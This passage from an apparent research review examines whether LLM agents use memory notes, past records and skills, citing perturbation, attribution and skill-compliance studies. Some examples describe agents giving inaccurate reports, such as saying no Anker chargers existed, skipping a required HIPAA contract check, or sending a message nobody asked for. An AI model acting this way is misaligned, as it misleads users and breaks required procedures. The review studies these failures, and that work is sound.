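| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Heuristics, solution templates and code fragments, with three similar past problems and the agent's answers | Competition mathematics (AIME), Game of 24, two sets of science and engineering questions (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro) |
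| ReasoningBank | Three short notes, with no raw records | WebArena |
| G-Memory | Records and insights shared by a team of agents | FEVER claims, ALFWorld household tasks |

WebArena consists of tasks on realistic websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a map and a content management system. A ReasoningBank note has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. The agent writes these notes based on its own successes and failures as it works through the tasks.

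All four systems put the retrieved text straight into the prompt, so a weak effect can't be explained by the agent failing to open a file. The study covered 13 models, but most of the detailed results come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen3 family, which are older than the models in most of the skill experiments.

### How the notes were altered

In one of ExpeL's raw records, an agent works out who died first, Fleetwood Sheppard or George William Whitaker. It searches for each man, learns that Sheppard died in 1698 and Whitaker in 1916, and answers correctly. Zhao and colleagues altered such records in three ways. The empty version keeps only the line that introduces the examples. The shuffled version puts the steps in random order, so the confirmation that the answer is correct comes before either search. The irrelevant version substitutes a record about something else. In the published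 example, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, and the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes".

They altered condensed notes in four ways. The table shows what happened to one of ExpeL's insights about searching Wikipedia.

| Version | What the agent reads below the introductory line |
|---|---|
| Original | "If a search repeatedly returns incorrect or unrelated information", add roles or relationships to the query |
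| Empty | Nothing |
| Corrupted | "If a search repeatedly returns CORRUPTED_746 or unrelated information", then the same advice with a few words missing or replaced |
| Irrelevant | "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | A row of asterisks and dots |

The corrupted version is a weaker test than the irrelevant and filler versions, which contain none of the original advice. Zhao and colleagues describe the corruption as reversing causes, changing conditions or replacing verbs, but in this example a careful reader can still recover nearly all the advice, so unchanged success is weak evidence that the agent ignored the note.

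None of the versions in the example gives the agent different but sensible advice. A note telling the agent to do the opposite, such as accept the first search result, would be a more sensitive test because researchers could count how often the agent did so.

### Raw records mattered more than short notes

Altering raw records usually lowered the success rate a lot, while changes to condensed notes usually had little effect. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in ExpeL with both GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the other Qwen3 models they tested. They also found it in G-Memory, whose raw records are examples written by people and logs of the agents' own work. The table shows G-Memory's results with Qwen3-235B on the 134 ALFWorld tasks. The task counts are calculated from the percentages.

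| What changed | Success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 105 |
| Agents' own records emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| Human-written records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% | 64 |
| Condensed notes replaced with filler | 77.6% | 104 |

Replacing the notes with symbols reduced the number of successful tasks by one, while replacing the human-written records reduced it by 41, far too large a drop to be chance. But the agents hadn't inherited those human-written records from earlier runs. Emptying the agents' own records reduced the number of successful tasks by nine. By McNemar's test, that drop is statistically significant only if at most four tasks went from failure to success.

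The two losses also came from different alterations. Emptying a record removes a good example, while replacing it with an irrelevant one also adds a bad example that the agent may copy. A model that imitates the record about Clara Novello's father would search for the wrong people and give an answer that doesn't fit the question. Some of the 41 lost tasks may reflect harm from the new records rather than the value of the old ones. Either way, the agents clearly responded to the records' contents.

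When agents receive both raw records and condensed notes, the notes might seem unimportant only because the records already contain the same information. ReasoningBank allows a check on this because its successors receive only notes. Zhao and colleagues ran it on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Corrupted, irrelevant and filler notes caused only small losses, and on the shopping and CMS tasks success sometimes stayed level or rose slightly.

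Removing ReasoningBank's notes lowered success, but replacing them with filler often did not. Filler contains no advice, so the agent can't have benefited from its meaning. The prompt's format is a more likely explanation. When the notes are removed, the prompt still includes the line that introduces past experience but has nothing after it, which may confuse the model. A list of symbols may be enough to avoid that. Testing this explanation would require another condition with neither the introductory line nor the notes.

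Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, a summary of the original work on the memory system, reports that agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash did 8.3% better on WebArena with the notes than without memory. The comparison shows that the system as a whole helped, but not how much of the gain depended on the advice, because the agents without memory lacked both the advice and the text around it. A third group of agents given filler text instead of advice would have separated the two, as placebo files do in experiments on skills.

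If the contrast between records and notes holds generally, a lineage that keeps only short lessons will pass on less than one that keeps full records. Zhao and colleagues propose three causes for the contrast: notes that are vague or don't fit the task, the model's own tendency to underuse them, and tasks that the model can do without help.

### Notes that led agents astray

To find out what was wrong with the notes, Zhao and colleagues looked at WebArena tasks that agents completed without ReasoningBank's notes but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types. In distraction, the agent drifts from the user's request towards something the notes suggest. In overreliance, it follows an outdated assumption about the website. In premature inference, it expects something to be there because of an earlier pattern, so it skips a check or stops too soon.

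Each cell below gives the percentages for distraction, overreliance and premature inference, in that order.

| Website | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 45 / 32 / 23 | 79 / 8 / 13 | 74 / 11 / 14 |
| CMS | 41 / 27 / 32 | 75 / 13 / 13 | 87 / 7 / 7 |
| Forum | 27 / 33 / 40 | 62 / 10 / 29 | 61 / 0 / 39 |
| Map | 19 / 31 / 50 | 74 / 11 / 15 | 73 / 9 / 18 |

The two Qwen3 models mostly failed through distraction, while Gemini's failures were spread more evenly across failure types. The agents that failed in these ways had taken the notes seriously, which is evidence against the idea that agents disregard them.

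The percentages also give some indication of how many outcomes changed. The smallest whole numbers that could produce Gemini's unrounded figures are 31 shopping tasks, 22 CMS tasks, 15 forum tasks and 16 map tasks, a total of 84 of the 584 tasks on these sites (14%). If the notes raised Gemini's overall success rate, they must have fixed more tasks than they broke, so at least 169 tasks (29%) had different outcomes with and without them. If the overall rate changed by only a few points, nearly all of these differences would have canceled out.

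Run-to-run noise could also account for much of it, since Zhao and colleagues list a temperature of 0.7 for these runs.

Some of their published examples link the agent's errors to the notes more clearly than others. In one, a user asked what refund to expect for an order canceled in 2022. A note advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this note, skipped the details and reported $2,126.32. Without the notes, the agent opened the details of a different order and reported $365.42. The evaluation marked the first answer as a failure and the second as a success.

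The evaluation may have been wrong. The order in the answer labeled correct was number 170, which is dated May 2023 in another of the paper's examples. The order in the answer labeled a failure was from October 2022, which at least matches the year in the request. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label these runs as successes or failures, and such labels can be mistaken. Whichever answer was right, the agent changed its behavior because of a specific sentence in a note.

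In a second example, the user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with notes followed their advice to search with precise keywords and saw only unrelated products. It then applied a note about incomplete search results and told the user there were no Anker chargers. The agent without notes pressed Enter after typing the search and found several, priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

The third example is less convincing. The agent with notes was asked for the most recent order being processed and reported a canceled order. Zhao and colleagues classify this as premature inference, but the reasoning they quote from the failed run never mentions a note. The agent may simply have misread the request.

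Notes can also change an agent's behavior in ways that success rates don't measure. According to Google Research, agents with ReasoningBank's notes took almost three fewer steps per task on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software repairs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in high-risk situations.

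### Looking inside the model

Zhao and colleagues also tried to measure how much each part of the prompt influenced the model's output. They used a form of integrated gradients, a method for tracing an output back to the inputs that affected it. They divided ExpeL's prompts into the standing instructions, the condensed notes, the raw records and the log of the current attempt.

The calculation starts from attention, the numbers that control how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. For each attention value A, the score is

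score = A × |∂L/∂A|

Here L is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the output text, and ∂L/∂A is the rate at which L changes with A. A token gets a high score if the model attends to it strongly and a small change in that attention would affect the prediction. Computing this for a long prompt takes a lot of memory, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by measuring how sensitive the loss was to each token's embedding and averaging the result over each part of the prompt.

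In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the condensed notes scored low in every layer. The raw records had moderate, steady scores, and the log of the current attempt scored highest in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in bias towards their immediate surroundings and that larger models have it too.

These scores are not causal effects, and they may understate how much the notes mattered, partly because Zhao and colleagues measured them only just before the agent's final action. Suppose a note tells the agent to look on the stove first, and it finds the pan there. By the last step, the pan's location is in the log of the current attempt, and the model no longer needs the note. The log would get the high score even though the note had determined where the agent looked. Measuring the scores at every step would help, especially at the first,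 when the log contains little.

Averaging over tokens can also hide the effect of a few decisive words in a long note. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole paragraph.

When Zhao and colleagues emptied the notes, the score for that part of the prompt rose in the early and middle layers, even though only the placeholder remained. They suggest that the model at first treats the position or formatting as a sign of useful information. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model is using the content. The result also fits the idea that an introductory line with nothing after it affects the model, which could help explain why empty notes did more harm than filler.

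### Tasks that need no notes

An agent has little reason to rely on notes for a task it can already do. Zhao and colleagues note that many of the tasks with weak effects were knowledge questions, where the model may have learned the facts in training. To examine this, they tested ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two other benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. The table gives the number of exactly correct answers.

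| Version | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Raw records emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Raw records shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Raw records irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Notes emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Notes corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Notes irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
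| Notes replaced with filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

Here even the raw records made no consistent difference. The 28 changes ranged from a loss of 5 questions to a gain of 7, and averaged a gain of 0.3.

One hundred questions are too few to detect small effects. If emptying the notes made three right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, which is the clearest possible 3-point loss, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. The 7-question gains could be significant if almost no right answers became wrong, but if 12 answers became right and 5 became wrong, the p-value would be 0.14.

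The changes also tend to go in the same direction within each column. With Qwen3-32B, all seven altered versions beat the unaltered one on 2Wiki and all seven did worse on MuSiQue. With Qwen3-14B, none did better on 2Wiki and six of the seven did better on MuSiQue. Every figure in a column is compared with the same unaltered run, so an unusually good or bad result in that run would produce this pattern. Repeating the unaltered run several times would be an easy way to improve the experiment.

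The table has no run with both the records and the notes removed, so ExpeL's memory as a whole could still have helped, since each might have made up for the loss of the other. The explanation based on prior knowledge is still plausible, and it agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that the most valuable parts of a skill were those the model wouldn't have written itself. But it doesn't fit every knowledge task neatly. Zhao and colleagues list FEVER among the benchmarks with low sensitivity, yet altering G-Memory's raw records clearly lowered its score there.

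### When condensed notes had larger effects

Notes should matter more if they contain facts the agent can't learn any other way. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied such a case, using tasks too long to fit in one context. When the harness replaces the context, the agent keeps only what it has saved in files, including a short summary of its progress. In the shopping tasks, for example, the agent makes a series of related purchases over six sessions. The harness clears the transcript after each session, so the agent has to write down the customer's requirements and what it has already bought.

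Blanking the agent's saved notes lowered success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. The replacement notes were in the normal format, so most of the loss must have come from their content. Success depended on the content of the notes much more here than in ReasoningBank.

But these notes differ from the lessons that one run usually leaves for another. The agent wrote them for itself during a single task, and they recorded plans, evidence and findings specific to that task. Luo and colleagues had also trained the model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. During training, the share of attempts in which the agent voluntarily saved something, reopened it and used it rose from 8.0% to 20.9%. The trained model averaged 54.4% success, compared with 17.4% for the original model with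 the same files, but training also improved the agent's other skills. A lineage can't change its weights this way, but a developer could train a model to use notes before the lineage begins.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared task scores with and without particular memories and found that the effect depended heavily on what the memories contained. Useful memories raised the score by 0.307 on average, a large gain given that agents with no memory scored between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on the type of task. Irrelevant memories lowered it by 0.009 and harmful ones by 0.033. The useful memories presumably held information that the tasks required, which general advice often lacks.

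*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) directly compares two kinds of condensed experience. A model reads the full log of an attempt and writes either a reflection or a list of separate facts, which the harness gives to later attempts. A reflection might recommend Python because a C program failed to compile for lack of libraries, while the fact list would record what the agent observed during the attempt. Both versions come from the same log and each take one model call, so a difference in results would reflect the kind of note rather than the amount of work behind it.

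The timing of a note may matter as well. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed up the perturbation study by letting agents decide when to consult their memory. While reasoning about its next step, an agent can write a marker that requests relevant experience before it acts. Across four memory systems and seven models, agents generally did better this way than when the harness supplied the experience only at the start or at every step.

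Agents tended to ask for experience when they were less certain what to write next. Removing it at those points lowered success, while supplying it at random points brought no comparable gain. So ReasoningBank's short notes, one of the four kinds of memory in the study, may have more influence when the agent receives them at a difficult decision than when they sit at the top of a long prompt. To test whether the content of a note matters, the researchers would need to answer some of the agent's requests with filler, because removing a note takes away both its content and its presence.

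*Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) added two layers of condensed experience to concrete records and found less consistent benefits when the model's weights were fixed. Lessons about individual problems helped in biology and physics, and broader rules helped in chemistry and materials science. The benefits were clearer when the researchers trained the model on the experience instead of only placing it in the prompt.

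Some studies have found condensed notes more useful than raw records, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' main result. *ReasoningBank* reports that its notes consistently outperformed memories made of raw records on web and software tasks. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for programming agents given experience from other kinds of programming work. GPT-5-mini had three attempts at each task and received three memories from different benchmarks. The counts below follow from the published success rates.

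| Memory supplied | Tasks solved (of 491) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | 52.3% |
| Raw records of commands and results | 262 | 53.4% |
| Extracted workflows | 264 | 53.8% |
| Summaries of the attempt | 268 | 54.6% |
| General insights | 275 | 56.0% |

The agent solved 13 more tasks with the insights than with the raw records. That margin would not be statistically significant if more than about 40 tasks had different outcomes under the two conditions, which is quite possible with 491 tasks. Kim and colleagues told the model to leave specific files and details out of the insights, so the notes were unusually general. They attribute the gains mainly to habits such as checking the structure of a project first and validating the result, but they did not test filler notes, so the comparison cannot confirm that the advice itself was responsible.

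The two sets of findings can still both be right, because notes can change an agent's behavior through their content without helping it. An agent that copies raw records closely will do well when the old task resembles the new one, and badly when it doesn't. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 28 of 89 tasks without memory, 24 with raw records from other benchmarks, and 32 with general insights.

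## Files that are ignored, misread or followed too closely

Some files have no effect because the successor never opens them. A successor that has loaded a file can handle it in several ways, which the table illustrates with the note that a project's API tests need a local copy of Redis.

| Outcome | What the successor does | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Followed properly | Starts Redis, then runs the API tests | It cites the note or takes a step that a run without the note didn't take |
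| Ignored | Runs the API tests without Redis | It never mentions the note and acts like a run without it |
| Misread | Starts Redis before every test in the project | It cites the note but gives it a meaning the text doesn't support |
| Overridden | Finds that the project has stopped using Redis, and leaves it off | It cites the note and gives a reason for departing from it |
| Followed against the task | Starts a local Redis although the user asked for a test on the shared server | It cites the note and breaks a requirement in the request |

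A researcher who reads only the log of a failed run may wrongly blame the agent's memory. An agent with a note about Redis, for example, may start Redis because a settings file mentions it, and would have done so without the note. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore compare each failed run with a successful run of the same task without memory. They find where the failed run went wrong and blame the memory only if the agent's reasoning refers to a note, or if its actions follow steps that a note prescribes and the other run didn't take. They don't blame a note merely because it shares a topic with the task.

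An agent that ignores a note can act the same way as one that reads the note and decides against it. Only the agent's written reasoning distinguishes the two cases, and because models don't write down every reason, some deliberate decisions will look like neglect.

An agent is right to override a file when it has better evidence than the file's writer had, such as an error message or a changed setting. It is also right to do so when the user's request conflicts with the file or the file was meant for a different kind of task. It isn't right to skip a step just because the step looks unnecessary. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Before sending patient data to an outside company, the agent must check that the required contract with that company exists. An agent that skips the check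 and happens to pick an approved company has still broken the procedure.

### The effect on tasks where the agent retrieved a skill

In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park measured what happens after a model retrieves a skill. They tested 17 models on samples of 80 short Python problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests, as well as on HumanEval+ and mathematics problems from Math500. The skill library held either nine coding skills, such as binary search, or eight mathematics skills. When a model called the search tool, the harness added the full text of the three best matches to the model's context. They also ran each task without the tool.

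Suppose that a model retrieves a skill on 40 of 80 tasks, with these results:

| Tasks | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 where it retrieves a skill | 36 (90%) | 30 (75%) | −15 pp |
| 40 where it retrieves nothing | 22 (55%) | 24 (60%) | +5 pp |
| All 80 | 58 (72.5%) | 54 (67.5%) | −5 pp |

A naive comparison looks only at the runs with the tool. The model got 75% right when it retrieved a skill and 60% when it didn't, so skills seem to add 15 points. But on the tasks where it retrieved a skill, the model did 15 points worse than it had done without the tool. Cho and Park call this paired difference the Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect, or RAE. The overall effect is the average of the changes in the two groups, weighted by their size:

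overall effect = (n_retrieved / n) × RAE + (n_skipped / n) × change on skipped tasks

= (40/80) × (−15) + (40/80) × (+5) = −5 pp

The naive comparison comes out positive because the model retrieved skills mostly for tasks it could already do. Without the tool, it solved 90% of those tasks and 55% of the others, a gap of 35 points. Adding the change in each group gives the naive figure:

35 + (−15) − 5 = +15 pp

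This kind of reversal was common in the real results. Cho and Park excluded four of the 17 models because those models retrieved skills too rarely on the coding tasks. The other 13 were each tested on three samples of MBPP+ and one of HumanEval+, which gave 52 cases. The naive figure and the RAE had opposite signs in 17 of them. Across all 52, the RAE was negative in 34 cases, zero in 6 and positive in 12. The table shows some of the largest effects.

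| Model and tasks | Naive comparison | RAE | Rescued | Broken | Tasks with a retrieved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP+ | +46.2 pp | −23.1 pp | 1 | 19 | 78 |
| Mistral Small 24B, MBPP+ | −37.9 pp | −45.5 pp | 1 | 31 | 66 |
| Qwen3-235B, HumanEval+ | −7.0 pp | +15.5 pp | 13 | 2 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Math500 | +14.2 pp | −39.4 pp | 3 | 42 | 99 |

DeepSeek's naive figure is especially weak, because it compares 78 tasks with the only two on which the model retrieved nothing.

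The RAE avoids that problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a skill's content, because the search tool itself seems to have disrupted Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. On Math500, Llama also lost about 44 points on the tasks where it retrieved nothing, according to the published totals. Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a skill there, yet its accuracy fell by 65.8 points when it had the tool.

Besides the filler, irrelevant and corrupted skills described earlier, Cho and Park tested a search that returned nothing, and the result supports the same conclusion. The RAE is undefined in that condition, so the table gives the overall effect on MBPP+.

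| What the search returned | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Real skills | −15.8 pp | −17.9 pp |
| Nothing | −10.0 pp | −15.4 pp |
| Filler text | −10.8 pp | −7.1 pp |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.4 pp | −17.9 pp |
| Corrupted skills | −9.6 pp | −17.5 pp |

When the search returned no results, both models still lost most of the accuracy they had lost with real skills. The comparison is rough because the runs with real skills covered three samples of tasks and the control runs covered only one of those samples. On the tasks included in both sets of runs, Gemini's RAE was 4 to 14 points worse with real skills than with filler, and DeepSeek's was 0 to 4 points better.

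To see how the models used the skills, Cho and Park had GPT-5.5 label the 85 runs in which DeepSeek or Gemini retrieved a skill and failed a task it had solved without the tool. GPT-5.5 didn't see the successful runs.

| Label | Broken tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the skill or worked independently | 58 | 68% |
| Used the skill appropriately | 10 | 12% |
| Misapplied or overapplied the skill | 8 | 9% |
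| Failed on output format | 8 | 9% |
| Unclear | 1 | 1% |

Looking only at broken tasks could exaggerate how often models ignore skills. Across all the runs in which it retrieved a skill, DeepSeek used the skill appropriately in 38% and made no clear use of it in 55%. Gemini used the skill appropriately in 13% of its runs with a retrieved skill and made no clear use of it in 78%.

DeepSeek did worse with a skill available even when it made no clear use of it. In those cases, it failed 31 tasks that it had solved without the skill and solved only 4 that it had failed. Run-to-run noise would have made the two numbers about equal, so the search tool or the extra text probably caused the difference.

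The percentages also make the labels look more precise than they are. Nine people relabeled 50 of the 85 runs. A majority agreed on a label for 42 of them, and the majority's label matched GPT-5.5's in 22. Agreement rose to 41 of 49 when Cho and Park reduced the labels to whether the model had engaged with the skill at all. Much of that agreement could be chance, since most runs fell into one category. Among the human labelers, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance rose only from 0.38 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. The finding that models often made no visible use of skills is fairly secure, but the 9% for misapplied skills is a rough guess.

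Cho and Park also warn that the agent selects the tasks that count towards its RAE. When they merged the coding skills into one, Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved it on 19 tasks instead of 70, and its RAE moved from +1.4 to −15.8 points. The −15.8 comes from three broken tasks. A model that searches only when it is stuck is scored on different tasks from one that always searches, so the RAE can't rank them by how well they use skills. A fair ranking would require loading the same skills on the same tasks for every model.

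### How much of a procedure agents carry out

A short Python problem rarely needs a procedure, so an agent can ignore a skill about binary search and still solve it. Dantanarayana and colleagues chose 11 public skills for work where following the procedure is part of the job, including security audits, clinical reports and treatment plans. They ran three tasks per skill, three times each, on Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

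For each task, GPT-5 drafted a list of the skill's requirements and their order, and experts corrected it. GPT-5 then judged which requirements each run had met. Agents working from the original SKILL.md met 26% to 54% of them on average, depending on the model.

The scoring is strict about order. If a skill requires checking the contract before transferring data, an agent that does both in the wrong order can fail both requirements. An agent that scores 54% may therefore have left out fewer than 46% of the steps.

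SIGIL is designed to avoid these failures. A model translates the skill once into a program, which then runs the steps in order and calls a model only where the skill needs judgment, such as deciding whether a text contains patient data. All four models scored 100% with programs translated by Opus 5 and at least 96.4% with programs from two other translators. GPT-5 could see the program's code as well as the log, which may have raised the scores it gave, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain it.

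The models could evidently carry out most of the steps when a program kept track of them. Llama often stopped early when it worked from the text, and it used 2.13 times as many tokens once the program made it finish. Rewording the skill helped much less. An automatic optimizer revised GPT-4o's instructions over 45 trials and raised the model's score from 32.6% to 37.2%.

When a lineage stores a program instead of written advice, the successor has less room to depart from a wrong step.

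Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, covered a wider range of work, with 79 skills, 177 tasks and eight models, each in Claude Code and in Codex. They scored three things. Trigger, g, is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it didn't. Compliance, C, is the weighted share of required actions it carried out, and Boundary, B, is the weighted share of prohibitions it respected. The combined score is

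SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

The table shows five of the 16 combinations. Compliance and Boundary cover only the runs in which the agent opened the skill.

| Model and harness | Opened the skill | Compliance | Boundary | SU, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 97.2% | 62.5% | 72.3% | 0.613 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 94.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 96.6% | 49.0% | 70.9% | 0.503 |
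| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 32.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.6-Max, Codex | 68.4% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 0.238 |

Even the best combinations carried out less than two thirds of a skill's required actions after opening it. GLM-5.1 opened skills a third as often as Opus 4.8 but followed them just as closely, so noticing a skill and following it are separate abilities. Agents did best with skills that name a tool or file format, and worse with those that call for open-ended planning in business analysis or software architecture.

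Putting a skill's full text into the opening prompt didn't fix poor compliance. When Han, Xu and colleagues did this in Codex, agents used the skill more often. But in tasks where an agent used the skill both with and without this change, it followed the skill about equally well. *SkillsBench* similarly describes harnesses in which agents acknowledged a skill's content and then worked without using it.

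Agents meet some of a skill's requirements without reading it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code opened the skill in 32.4% of runs and met 58.8% of the requirements in those runs. Its average over all runs was 43.9%, so it must have met about 37% of the requirements when it didn't open the skill. Han, Xu and colleagues had tried to remove any requirement that a strong model would meet from the task description alone, but apparently some remained. Opening the skill seems to have raised compliance by about 22 percentage points, although the tasks on which the agent opened it may have differed from the rest.

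An agent that follows only part of a procedure may do worse than one that follows none of it. Han, Xu and colleagues compared each of 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill with a run of the same task and model without skills. Agents with an SU below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without a skill, and those above it completed more. The suggested reason is that an agent commits to an unfamiliar tool or format and then doesn't finish the work with it.

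That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is biased toward it. A run that crashes or runs out of time will score badly on both compliance and completion, whatever the cause. Sorting runs by compliance puts these failures in the low-compliance group, while the matching runs without skills include only the usual share of them. Cutting off the skill's text halfway through for a random set of tasks would be a cleaner test.

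### When following the procedure is the mistake

Following a skill closely helps only if the procedure suits the task and the agent can carry it out. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 87 SkillsBench tasks, using three models in each of three harnesses and prompting the agents to consult and use the skills. Average pass rates rose in all nine model-harness combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but on 32 tasks (37%) the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. With only three runs per condition, chance could account for many of those reversals.

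In one task, the agent had to schedule exams in blocks and could use an exact solver, a heuristic search, or a mix of the two. The skills recommended integer programming, which is an exact method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, once using a simple search that improves a schedule step by step, but ran out of time in all three runs with them. In one failed run, the logs show that it left terms out of the formula it was trying to optimize, corrected the formula, and then spent the rest of its time debugging the solver.

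GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. In one run, its solver process also died, so GPT-5.5 switched to a heuristic method, kept a workable schedule and checked the final files. Although this would have lowered a compliance score, it was a correct override, because the task allowed either method and the agent had seen the recommended one fail.

Cheng and colleagues used logs like these to distinguish guidance that agents followed, skipped or adapted, but they don't report how often each happened. They also tested whether agents use skills better with a plan. On 41 tasks with at least three skills each, they kept the skills the same and added instructions for combining them. A plan that named the files to pass from one step to the next raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points over a general instruction to use the skills.

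On a task that involved reading receipts and filling in a spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with a plan that had it save the text from each receipt before extracting dates and totals, and failed all three without that plan. In one run, it went back to the saved text, corrected the extracted values and rebuilt the spreadsheet. People wrote the plans for each task, so the gain may partly reflect their understanding of the task rather than better use of the skills.

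### Trusting a wrong lesson

Lessons an agent writes from earlier runs are riskier than skills written by experts, because the agent often had to guess why it succeeded or failed. Lee, Choi and colleagues studied memory-induced degradation, in which an agent with memory fails a task it would have solved without memory. They built memories from runs on training tasks, froze them, and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with them on new tasks from five benchmarks, including ALFWorld and AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks across simulated apps.

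They define two rates, using the majority result of three runs without memory as the baseline:

Gain = P(success with memory | baseline failure)

Regression = P(failure with memory | baseline success)

Running the agent again without memory gave a Regression of 9.7% from noise alone. Existing memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, had similar or higher rates. Even a rate near 9.7% may include failures caused by the notes, because notes can also prevent failures on tasks the agent usually solves, which lowers the total.

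Lee, Choi and colleagues looked for the new ones by examining 355 cases in which the agent failed with memory on a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. GPT-5.6 Sol classified each case using their evidence rule.

| Cause of the failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong note | 70 | 20% |
| It followed a sound note outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| It misused a sound and relevant note | 45 | 13% |
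| It followed a sound note although a better one was available | 28 | 8% |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% |

The agent acted on a note in 184 cases (52%). In most of these, it understood the note but trusted it too much, as in Zhao and colleagues' examples of overreliance. Misuse accounted for only 45 cases.

One note from ExpeL gave the wrong end condition for an ALFWorld task in which the agent examines an object under a lamp. According to the note, the task ends once the object is next to the lit lamp, but the agent has to be holding the object. Following the note, the agent turned on a lamp beside a vase and declared the task finished. One of the runs the note was based on contradicted it. In that run, a pencil had been lying beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

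Another failure came from a note that gave good advice. In AppWorld, a user asked the agent to do what Ronald had requested in his last message, which was to place an Amazon order and send a payment request. A note from an earlier task advised replying by text when a contact asks for information. The agent did the work and then texted Ronald a confirmation that nobody had asked for, so it failed the check for unwanted changes.

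The 52% may be too high. Agents with notes in their prompts often mention them, and the judge could count a note as the cause of a failure that would have happened anyway. Running the same judge on agents with harmless placebo notes would show how often it makes this mistake.

Lee, Choi and colleagues also tested a remedy called WikiTrace, in which each lesson links to the full log of the run behind it. The agent is instructed to check that log when a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. Adding the links reduced regression from 6.5% to 4.5% and failures from wrong or out-of-scope notes from 26 to 13. Agents can therefore override a bad lesson if they can check it. On the text-based benchmarks, they revised a lesson in 24% of the runs in which they opened a log.

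### Copying past answers, errors included

Full records carry a similar danger, because an agent may copy an earlier run's actions without checking them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this tendency experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They studied agents that answer questions about health records, predict a car's path, or identify attacks on a network. Before each task, the harness retrieved one to four similar past tasks along with the agent's answers.

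The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The effect of storing mistakes is stronger evidence. Xiong and colleagues started each agent with the same memory and varied what it could add. The table gives success rates for GPT-4o-mini.

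| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent did 8 points worse when it stored every attempt than when it stored nothing new. To test whether errors in the records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same past situations but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Success rose immediately, and for the agent that stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on. Since only the stored paths differed, this is strong evidence that the agent copied errors and then saved the results for later runs to copy.

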